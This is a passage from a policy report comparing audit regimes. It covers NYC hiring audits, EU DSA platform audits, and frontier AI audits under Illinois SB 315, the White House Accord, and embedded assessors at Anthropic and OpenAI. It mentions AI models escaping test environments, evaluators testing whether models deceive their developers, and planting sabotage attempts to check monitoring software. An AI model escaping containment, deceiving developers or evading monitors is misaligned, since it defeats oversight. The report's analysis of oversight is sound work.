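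The EEOC is also dropping the federal material behind New York's audits. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 report, and in December it voted 2–1 to end the data collection, as Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. Its plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date.

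New York could keep using the impact ratio if the guidelines were lost, because the city wrote the formula into its own rules. The categories are more vulnerable, because the rules define them by referring to what employers must report on the EEO-1. The city could easily fix this by listing the categories itself, and could add age at the same time. Drafters who borrow from another agency's form should copy the text they need, since the agency can abolish the form without consulting them.

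### How the EU's platform audits work

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to much more than algorithms. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the Act. Their duties range from answering complaints to assessing "systemic risks", such as the spread of disinformation. Their recommender systems, which choose what users see, must also include an option that doesn't rely on profiling.

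The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these audits in October 2023, and they took effect in 2024. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A positive conclusion requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels in INTOSAI's principles. The auditor must also state the criteria used, which can draw on "benchmarks used by the audited provider". An auditor with doubts about a platform's benchmark can comment on it and still reach a positive conclusion.

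Most platforms hired one of the big accounting firms. The first round produced 19 reports by the end of 2024. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat), KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025).

### Who decides what "timely" means

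The DSA uses many words without defining them exactly, such as "timely", "promptly" and "frequently". In its audit of Facebook, EY generally copied the legal text into its report as the criterion and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms". Holznagel couldn't find any place where EY rejected one of Meta's definitions.

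Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. That may well be reasonable, but a platform that chose 30 days and answered in 29 could also pass, as Dogwood did with its five-day deadline for closing accounts. Facebook also decided that a user "frequently" posts clearly illegal content after seven violations in a year, and it then blocks the user's content in the affected region for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous to offenders.

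Accountants have reason to be cautious, because courts decide what a law means and different auditors might set different deadlines. But auditors can provide useful information without settling the law. EY had five social media clients and could have compared their deadlines, if confidentiality rules allowed. FTI used readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were clear, and published its benchmark.

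Auditors were just as cautious about systemic risks. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) explains that in the first round they mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a safeguard. Only X received negative conclusions on its systemic risk duties. FTI wrote that it had seen no evidence that X's assessments were robust and effective.

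EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six in its audit of TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating the platforms' compliance with them. The auditors argued that the investigations might produce contrary evidence. As a result, the audits provided the least information on the subjects that most concerned the Commission. FTI audited X's risk assessments despite an open investigation, so EY and KPMG could probably have done the same.

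The reports also contain little about the algorithms. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and the reports on TikTok and LinkedIn contained similar statements. EY did inspect the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system to check whether its main factors matched the public description, but that doesn't show whether the system promotes harmful videos.

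### Two rounds of results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first 19 reports with the 23 from the second round. Its counts are useful, although KPMG audits platforms itself and so isn't disinterested. The first-round counts below are calculated from KPMG's percentages.

| Result | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative overall | 16 reports | 19 reports |
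| Positive with comments overall | 1 report | 1 report |
| Positive overall | None | 1 report |
| No overall opinion | 2 reports | 2 reports |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round, probably because it includes the two that KPMG lists as having no overall opinion.

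One negative conclusion makes the whole audit report negative, so a platform can meet nearly all its duties and still fail overall. The results for individual duties are more informative, but their percentages leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion for 17% or 18% of platforms on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

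Results appear to have improved in some areas. Negative conclusions on recommender systems fell from 13–25% in the first round to zero. But negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to promptly notify people of decisions on illegal content they had reported. That duty is relatively easy to test, because an auditor can compare the time of a report with the time of the reply.

Some of the changes may have more to do with auditors than with platforms. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second. Its second auditor judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each result to every duty within the article, so one failure could count as several.

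X's audit results moved in the opposite direction, from negative conclusions on systemic risk in the first audit to no negative conclusion on any duty in the second. X (2025) published the second audit as an "Independent Service Auditor's Report" with a statement from management, a layout familiar from SOC 2 reports. The auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations. Similar circumstances led to a different result for Facebook and Instagram, whose auditor gave no overall opinion because of investigations.

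In December 2025 the Commission fined X because its advertising database lacked essential data and was hard to access. The fine may relate to a different period from the audit, so it doesn't prove that the auditor was wrong, but it shows why a supervisor should keep checking a platform even after a clean audit.

The Commission has also started to replace platforms' benchmarks with its own. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on protecting minors, and KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for that duty in later audits. Auditors will then be able to compare a platform's age checks with the guidelines rather than with the platform's own idea of what is "appropriate".

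### Which standard is stronger

The four questions used earlier to sort weak standards from strong ones give different answers for the two laws.

| Question | New York City | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion? | The city sets the calculation, but employers decide whether the law covers their tools. | The Act sets the duties, but platforms define many of the terms. |
| Can the auditor obtain evidence that the firm did not select? | The rules leave access largely to the auditor and the firm. | Yes, the Act gives auditors access to all relevant data, though many used it cautiously. |
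| Could a firm with ordinary practice fail? | It can fail to hold or publish a proper audit, but no ratio counts as a failure. | Yes, and most platforms have failed at least one duty. |
| Can the standard be raised later? | Yes, the city can amend its rules. | Yes, the Commission is already adding guidelines. |

The EU has the stronger standard, mainly because a platform can fail its audit and the auditor has a right to the data. The standard's weakness is how auditors apply it, which the Commission can change with better guidance. New York would need to change its rules, starting with who decides whether a tool is covered. The EU's advantage is still partly theoretical, and Solarova and Pecher (2026) observe that little is known about how well the audits ensure that algorithms comply.

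### Whether a thin first audit is worth having

Defenders of both laws can reply that a government needs experienced auditors and examples of what goes wrong before it can require good audits, and that the first audits provide both. Wright and colleagues, who criticise Local Law 144 heavily, credit it with creating a market for auditors and a place to experiment with methods. The European Commission likewise expects early audits to inform its supervision.

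Some evidence supports this view. Gerchick and colleagues found 11 organisations doing the New York audits, and some of these organisations have proposed ways to improve the requirements. The researchers could write ten detailed recommendations because they had 116 audits to study. In the EU, the public now knows what Facebook means by "timely" and can debate it.

But auditors can also get used to easy work. Three firms produced more than half of New York's audit reports, and a stricter test would cost them money to develop and could drive away clients. After interviewing 16 experts and practitioners, Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. Connecticut, which could draw on New York's experience, chose notices over audits. Holznagel warns against letting the EU's inadequate first audits shape the standards for later rounds.

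New York has no central collection of audits, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding them and extracting the results. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could verify it. If the city had required employers to submit each audit as a spreadsheet with the same columns, anyone could have compared the 2023 and 2024 results in an afternoon.

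A limited first audit is worth having if the law requires the results to be kept and sets a date for using them to write a stricter standard. The EU meets the first condition better than New York, because platforms must send their reports to regulators as well as publish them. Illinois lawmakers can still meet both conditions before audits of frontier developers begin there in 2028.

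## Audits of frontier AI developers: the rules and the first assessments

Illinois lawmakers have already met part of the first condition. The official summary of their law, in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, includes retention and publication requirements for audit results but no date for tightening the standard. Six AI companies have promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work inside their companies. The first working definition of a frontier AI audit could therefore come from a law, a company's promise or a private agreement with an assessor.

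### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Act requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement applies to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

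Senators filed four floor amendments between 11 and 21 May, and both houses had passed the bill by 29 May, with five votes against it in the Senate and none in the House. The bill probably moved quickly in part because much of its text already existed. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the drafters borrowed many of the core obligations from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act; the audit is the main addition.

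Illinois's audit and framework requirements both begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first auditors will still have some history to examine, because California has required published frameworks since January 2026.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write about themselves. That is true, but the auditor will still spend much of the time checking those documents. A large developer must "create, implement, publish, and annually update" its framework, and "implement" is the important word for Alder's auditor, who has to compare what Alder's staff did with what Alder promised.

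The state wrote the benchmark for some of the other duties, so an audit of compliance could mix two kinds of criteria.

| Duty in the Act | What an auditor could check | Who wrote the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on the required subjects | Whether it covers each subject | The state |
| Implement the framework | Whether staff kept its promises | The developer |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model before deploying it | The date of the report against the date of deployment | The state |
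| Report critical safety incidents | The company's incident log against its reports to the state | The state |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The summaries against the full assessments | The state for the summary, the developer for most of the assessment |

The second row probably matters most for safety, because the framework contains the company's thresholds and safeguards. It's also the row where the company can make its own audit easier.

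The audit standard should require auditors to compare a developer's conduct with the version of its framework that was in force at the time. Suppose Alder's framework says that staff will stop using a new model internally if it succeeds in more than 20% of simulated cyberattacks, until stronger safeguards are in place. In April a model succeeds in 23%, and staff keep using it without stronger safeguards. In May Alder publishes a new version of the framework that raises the threshold to 30%. An auditor who arrives in December and tests the year's records against the current framework will miss a serious breach of the April version. The auditor therefore needs every dated version.

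Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the Illinois, California and New York laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. If an Illinois auditor reports that Alder broke its framework, officials in the other two states could use the finding as a lead. That makes the audit more useful, but it also gives Alder more reason to dispute the auditor's wording, because the finding could cause it trouble in all three states.

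### The clauses that decide how strong the audit is

The official summary covers access, reporting, retention and publication in half a sentence, but how well the audit works will depend on the details of those clauses. Anyone preparing for 2028 would benefit from reading them and considering how they would apply to an uncooperative firm.

Access should let the auditor choose the records. Suppose Alder promises that staff will review every alert from its monitoring software within a day, and that they were late with 2% of last year's 5,000 alerts. An auditor who draws 25 alerts at random, the number in the payroll example, will see no late ones about 60% of the time:

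chance of finding no late alerts = 0.98^25 ≈ 0.60

With 150 alerts, the chance falls to about 5%. An auditor who can query the whole log can check all 5,000 alerts in a few minutes and doesn't need a sample. If Alder can insist on sending extracts instead, the auditor learns little from either sample.

An auditor can lack independence even if Alder owns no part of it. If it also sells Alder advice on writing frameworks, it would have to criticise its own work. If it earns half its income from Alder, it would struggle if it lost the contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm. They also propose a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The experience an auditor needs is harder to define, since almost nobody has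 audited a frontier developer. Requiring five years of such experience would exclude everyone, but accepting general audit experience could admit a firm that has never tested a model.

Redaction can weaken a useful report. A developer has good reason to hide the details of a security vulnerability from the public, but no good reason to hide them from the state. A supervisor with only the public version can't tell whether Alder removed a password or a failed test. The Act exempts specified information from public records requests, which weakens the main objection to giving officials more than the public gets. It would be strongest for the auditor to send the complete report straight to the state, before Alder marks anything for redaction.

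Retention should cover the auditor's working papers as well as the report. Otherwise a later reviewer could read that Alder passed but couldn't find out which alerts the auditor examined. Researchers studying New York City's hiring audits have already had to do a lot of work because nobody collects the results.

The Act also provides for "interoperability" with some other regulatory regimes, which could save companies from writing the same report more than once. But if a developer can satisfy an Illinois duty with a document it wrote for another regime, the auditor needs to know which regime's wording applies.

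The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency enforce the Act, and private citizens can't sue under it. If an auditor finds a breach and neither office acts, the finding may have little effect beyond embarrassing the developer. The agency must prepare annual reports and issue guidance, in consultation with the attorney general. That guidance is the obvious place to settle some of these questions before the first audits.

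### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document using the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes its contents in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

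1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
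4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Banks and listed companies organise themselves in much the same way, with one group of staff running the controls, another checking them, and an auditor and a board committee further removed. Most of the Accord therefore follows existing practice, though largely that of other industries. Only the clause on unintended access, which followed the summer's escapes from test environments, clearly responds to a harm that had already happened.

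It is also the easiest part to turn into a criterion. An auditor could test the claim "No model entered an outside system without authorisation this year" by looking for counterexamples in network logs, but would need a definition of "working" before testing "Controls over model capabilities are working".

The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies that auditors will examine are also drafting the standards.

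That arrangement has some benefits. Engineers at six rival companies will know more about monitoring a frontier model than almost any official, and a company with strong controls may push the others to match them. But if they all have to agree, the company with the weakest controls has a veto, and the resulting standard could be weaker than even the median company's controls.

### Hiring an auditor before writing the standard

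The Accord included no dates, but the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| By | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to monitor model safety |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
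| End of 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance with the Accord |

The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, and no deadline requires the auditor to finish anything. The commitments are still voluntary.

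A company can also hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will check. A contract signed on 31 December has to name some criterion. If it names the company's existing framework, the auditor can start at once, but the new standards won't affect the audit. If it names "the minimum internal standards that the company adopts in January", the company can write those standards after hearing how the auditor plans to test them. The contract could also let the auditor choose the criteria, which Brundage and colleagues would prefer, but most companies' lawyers would be reluctant to agree to that.

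One reason to hire the auditor first is that an auditor who reads the draft in January can object that "adequate monitoring" is untestable while the wording is still easy to change. The FDA's software pilot suffered because officials had no fixed criteria when they visited the companies, and a few weeks of an auditor's criticism might prevent the same problem. But the auditor could end up writing the standard and then checking the company against it. Alder could avoid this by hiring one firm to comment on the draft and another to do the audit.

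The wording also leaves some doubt about the auditor's job. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House's statement commits the companies to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This could mean that both the team and the auditor monitor model safety, or that only the team does and the auditor assesses controls, as the Accord describes. An auditor assessing controls might confirm that Alder reviews its alerts on time, while one monitoring model safety would have to find out whether the alerts catch dangerous behaviour. That requires access to the model and people who know how to attack it.

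The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean that the six companies adopt one common minimum or that each writes its own. A common minimum would let readers compare the companies and make it harder for any one company to weaken the standard unnoticed. Separate minimums would repeat the problem of Dogwood's five days and Elm's one hour.

### Who counts as an auditor

Neither the Accord's four layers nor the December deadlines specify what qualifications the external auditor needs. An accounting firm, a cybersecurity company or a nonprofit research group might all qualify. The third layer allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so Anthropic and OpenAI could arguably satisfy it with the assessors they brought in this autumn, in which case the commitment might require nothing new of them.

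Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" and attacks what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the deal. The question is fair, since the peer reviewers who check SOC 2 examinations have had trouble even with established criteria. But Desai runs Schellman, the AIUC-1 auditor, and the article discloses that the firm sells the accredited services it discusses. Allowing only accredited firms to do these audits would protect the public from incompetent auditors, but it would also protect Schellman from competitors such as a small nonprofit that is good at testing models and has never applied for accreditation.

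Brundage and colleagues make a fuller proposal, in which a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Some co-authors have interests too, because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, now three of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, or for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells certification and insurance. The paper says its co-authors need not agree with all of it.

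Almost everyone who knows enough to propose qualifications for AI auditors could profit from them, so a supervisor can't avoid conflicts of interest by ignoring interested parties. It can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on credentials, such as how well applicants review mock release files from which a failed safety test has been removed. A small nonprofit and a large accounting firm could both be assessed this way.

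### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives evaluators the deepest access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and likened them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

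METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what has changed. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, lists non-public evidence METR had used in a previous review: a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic removed before publication, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on such evidence. But Anthropic had supplied all three items, so METR could learn of a worrying message in an engineer's chat channel only by asking the right question and getting a full answer.

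Someone with an employee's access could find the message by searching, but how much of the company they could search depends on which employee's access they have. At many firms, engineers can read most of the code and company secretaries can read the board's papers, but neither can read the other's material. An assessor who wants to know why Alder released a model might need both. "Employee-like" is therefore a good start for an access clause, but a standard would have to list the systems and documents the assessor can see.

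METR lacks the legal protections of a bank examiner, who works for a public body and whose examination the bank can't limit or end. A bank also can't choose its examiner. But METR can publish its findings, while examiners' ratings are confidential. If resident examiners had been able to publish their criticisms of Washington Mutual's lending, depositors and investors might have reacted years before the bank failed. The case also shows that access doesn't guarantee a critical rating, since those examiners saw the problems and still rated the bank a 2.

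METR has also been careful about the word "audit". *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post from before these arrangements, states that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. METR's access has grown a great deal since then, but the distinction between evaluating and auditing is still useful because an evaluator, unlike an auditor, can report a dangerous weakness in a model's monitoring without deciding whether the company has passed or failed.

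Funding also affects an evaluator's independence. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, for work that includes assessing risks and investigating AI incidents. An evaluator with that much money can risk losing a developer's goodwill more easily than an audit firm can risk losing a client. But it still needs the developer's permission for access.

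### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving them early versions of models and letting them apply their own methods to a particular question. For GPT-5, outside groups examined subjects such as scheming, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. These tests could reveal a lot about a model, but very little about whether OpenAI's staff followed the company's rules.

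In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) announced agreements to bring assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire into the company. Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive their developers, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to understand what happens inside models. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

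Four specialists may find more problems than one generalist. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary skills, and OpenAI's arrangement looks a little like one. The risk is that some subjects go unexamined. Suppose that at Alder one group examines deception, another examines monitoring, and two others study the model's internal workings. All four might do excellent work while nobody looks at how Alder protects the model's weights from theft. Someone needs to publish a list of the subjects that no assessor covers.

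Alder can only request a delay in publication, so an assessor can presumably refuse, but one that wants to be invited back next year may be reluctant to. If Alder releases a model in March and the assessor agrees to a 90-day delay, millions of people could use the model for three months before they can read about its faults. A fixed limit on delays, with an exception only for security holes that Alder hasn't yet closed, would save the assessor from having to argue over each request.

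METR now works inside both companies, which is useful for deciding how strict a standard should be. For example, it may learn that one company reviews monitoring alerts in an hour and the other in a week. EY had similar access to five social media platforms but never compared their deadlines. Confidentiality may prevent METR from naming the companies, but it could perhaps publish the range of review times. However, a blind spot at METR would affect the assessments of two leading developers.

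### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence to place in these assessments. An AAL describes how well an auditor has checked a claim. It doesn't measure how demanding the criterion is, so an auditor could in principle give very high assurance that Dogwood closes accounts within its lenient five days.

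At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the highest level of practice at the time and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.

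AAL-3 goes further, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level was feasible in January. AAL-4 is very hard to reach because the auditor would have to know, for example, that Alder has no second set of logs and no secret training run in an undisclosed data centre.

OpenAI's earlier external tests belong at AAL-1 because outside groups tested particular models under conditions that OpenAI arranged. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report also belongs at AAL-1, though near the top of that level. The review examined a claim about the company's risks and used confidential documents, but Anthropic supplied those documents.

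METR's new position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because six people who can look things up for themselves rely less on what the company tells them. Whether they fully reach AAL-2 depends on how much of the company they examine. If they study sabotage risks but not security or incident handling, they will have AAL-2 access, but their assessment won't be company-wide. They are well short of AAL-4, because colleagues can deceive an employee.

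OpenAI's embedded assessors fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Being inside the company should help them check its statements, but each group has an agreed scope, so none necessarily sees the whole. OpenAI could move the arrangement closer to AAL-2 by asking one group to combine the findings and giving it access to fill the gaps.

An Illinois audit can't be placed on the AAL scale until someone carries one out. An auditor who reads the framework, interviews a few managers and accepts their documents would reach AAL-1 at best. One who can query logs and interview any employee could reach AAL-2. The Accord leaves the level even more open, because a company could hire an auditor for work at any level, or for work too limited to reach AAL-1.

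An AAL is also valid only for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Illinois's annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as how the board handles warnings. For a model the company modifies every month, Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated checks and a new review after each major release or serious incident. Embedded assessors are well placed to do this because they are already at the company when something changes.

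### How the four arrangements compare

The earlier questions about weak and strong standards give different results here.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion? | The state sets the duties, and the developer writes its own framework. | The companies | There is no fixed criterion, and METR reaches its own judgement. | There is no fixed criterion, and OpenAI and each group agree the scope. |
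| Can the auditor obtain evidence that the firm did not select? | It depends on how the access clause works in practice. | The four layers include no right of access. | Largely yes, as far as an employee's access goes | Probably, within the agreed scope |
| Could a firm with ordinary practice fail? | Yes, by breaking its framework or missing a required report | It could miss a deadline, but would hardly fail standards it wrote itself. | It can't fail, but METR can publish criticism. | It can't fail, but each group can publish criticism. |
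| Can the standard be raised later? | Yes, by amendment and perhaps by guidance | Yes, if the companies agree | Yes, if both sides agree | Yes, if both sides agree |

The Accord is the weakest of the four arrangements, at least until the companies publish their minimum standards. The Illinois arrangement is the only one with legal force and the only one a company can clearly fail, but its most important criterion still comes from the company's own framework. The embedded assessors may see far more than an Illinois auditor, but they have no fixed criteria for judging what they see, and nobody has to act on what they find.

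This suggests combining embedded access with a legal duty and criteria that the state writes. But the access and the legal requirements are developing separately, and either could become normal without the other.

### Whether embedded access is a good precedent

The first argument in its favour is feasibility, which OSHA failed to prove for its chemical limits. A supervisor who wants to require deep access for auditors can now point to two leading developers that already give it to outsiders. Companies will find it harder to argue that such access would expose too many secrets or disrupt their work. An AI supervisor could also interpret "current" practice as the FDA does, and expect every developer to give auditors as much access as the most open one does.

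The publication terms also help. Many outside assessments of AI have been done under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used confidential information. Anthropic has now given up its veto over METR's reports, so any developer that insists on one will have to explain why.

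Sceptics can still object that the developers chose the evaluators, what they would see and, at OpenAI, what they would study. Anthropic gave METR more access than it gives its other evaluators, so evaluators know that the company can vary how much they get. The developer also decides whether to renew the arrangement. Readers cannot check whether METR softens its reports for these reasons, though it may never do so.

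Even a narrow redaction can hide an assessment's main finding. Suppose an assessor at Alder plants 200 sabotage attempts, and the monitoring software misses 60 of them. Alder asks to redact only the number missed, because attackers could exploit it. Readers of the published report then can't tell whether the software missed 3% of the attempts or 30%. The assessor could limit the damage by stating whether the missing text would change a reader's conclusion, and by giving the full version to a supervisor.

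Access might also make the records worse. Once Birch's engineers know that an outsider reads the chat archive, they could start having their difficult arguments over lunch instead. The FDA kept its investigators away from internal audits for decades out of a similar worry. Embedded assessors have an advantage over an annual visitor here because they may be present for those conversations. But people who share an office for a year can become friends, and an assessor may find it awkward to accuse a friend of hiding a test result. Replacing two of the six assessors every year would reduce that risk while keeping some of the team's knowledge of the company.

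Security is one good reason for developers to want some control over auditors' access. In 2026, METR disclosed two incidents in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor who can read a frontier developer's most sensitive records becomes a target for the same thieves as the developer, so an access rule should come with security requirements for auditors. The risk of theft justifies making an assessor read certain files on a company computer in a locked room, but not letting the company decide which files the assessor can see.

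The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give assessors is, on balance, a precedent worth copying, but the terms attached to it are not. Their agreements are probably better than anything a legislature would have obtained from the two companies in 2026, and waiting for a perfect law before letting assessors in would be a waste. But if later drafters copy the agreements whole, as California copied the companies' frameworks, they will also copy the developer's power to choose the assessor, agree on the scope and edit the result. Illinois officials have until January 2028 to avoid that. They could ask both companies for the text of their agreements, keep the clauses on access, and write the clauses on scope, redaction and delay themselves.

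## Why early standards persist and how to keep them open to change

Illinois officials could tighten their audit rules after 2028, but the history of older industries suggests waiting will make this harder. OSHA's chemical limits from 1971 are still in force, FDA investigators used QSIT for more than 26 years, and the Basel Committee did not abandon banks' own models of operational risk until 2017. Economists, accounting scholars and sociologists have each explained why early choices last.

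### Increasing returns and switching costs

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why typists still used a keyboard layout from the 1870s. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the layout most typists knew, so each new user of QWERTY gave the next person another reason to choose it. The main expense of switching layouts was retraining typists, since typewriters were cheap to convert.

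Audit standards work in much the same way. Auditors learn to apply the first standard, developers build their logs around it, and software companies sell templates for it. If twenty audit firms already know how to check committee minutes like Alder's, a new audit firm will probably learn to check minutes too.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how sensible choices can add up to a poor result. In one example, the first adopter of technology A gets a payoff of 10, while the first adopter of technology B would get 4. Both payoffs rise as more people adopt the technology, but B's rises three times as fast. After 50 adoptions, A's payoff is 15, while B's would have been 19 with the same number. Each adopter still chooses A because it offers more at the time, so B never gets the users it needs to overtake A.

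A supervisor choosing between two audit criteria could make the same mistake. Auditors can check meeting minutes competently in the first year. Planting sabotage attempts to test a developer's monitoring software would go badly at first, because few auditors have done it. A supervisor who compares first-year results will choose the check of minutes, and auditors won't get the practice that would have made the other test better.

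### Organisations that become auditable

Switching costs can keep firms on a standard they dislike. A standard can also change the firms themselves, as the accounting scholar Michael Power described in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors can't just examine an organisation as they find it, because much of its work leaves nothing to check. The organisation therefore creates procedures, records and performance measures for them to examine. Auditors come to spend more of their time on these controls and less on the work the controls are supposed to govern.

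At Cedar, two engineers spend a week trying to break each model and write nothing down. If the supervisor adopted a rule requiring minutes, Cedar would have to change. Power distinguished two ways organisations respond to audits. In "decoupling", Cedar would set up a committee to satisfy the auditor while the engineers carried on as before. In "colonisation", the audit would change the work itself, and the engineers might spend two days of the week documenting their tests, leaving three for testing.

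Either response would mislead the next group of drafters. If they visited ten developers five years later, they would find that all ten had committees that kept minutes, and could reasonably conclude that careful developers hold committee meetings. They would then base the supervisor's second rule on an "existing practice" that developers had adopted because of the first.

Power drew mainly on British examples and didn't measure how much work audits displaced, so the argument is more useful for identifying a danger than for estimating its size. Becoming auditable can also improve a firm. If Cedar's engineers recorded what they tried and what happened, their successors could learn from it.

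### When courts accept the paperwork

A standard becomes still harder to change once courts treat compliance with it as evidence of good conduct. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but left much of what they had to do unclear. Employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and, later, anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, found that these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and later in court. They call the process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations a law regulates help decide what it means.

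The researchers coded 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. In some, the judge only mentioned an employer's procedures, while in others the judge treated them as relevant to the case. In the strongest category, deference, the judge inferred from a procedure's existence that the employer hadn't discriminated, without examining whether the procedure worked. Deference became more common over the period and was most likely when the people suing had little power. In a sample of federal civil rights cases from the same 35 years, employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned this way.

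The figures show that judges often skipped the step that would have let them check whether they were deciding these cases correctly. They don't show how many cases judges got wrong, because employers with grievance procedures may really have discriminated less and most disputes never lead to a written opinion.

The US Supreme Court gave such procedures a formal role in 1998, in two cases about sexual harassment by supervisors. If the harassment didn't lead to a dismissal or similar official action, an employer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. Courts can still examine whether a procedure was any good, but this defense gives every employer a legal reason to have one.

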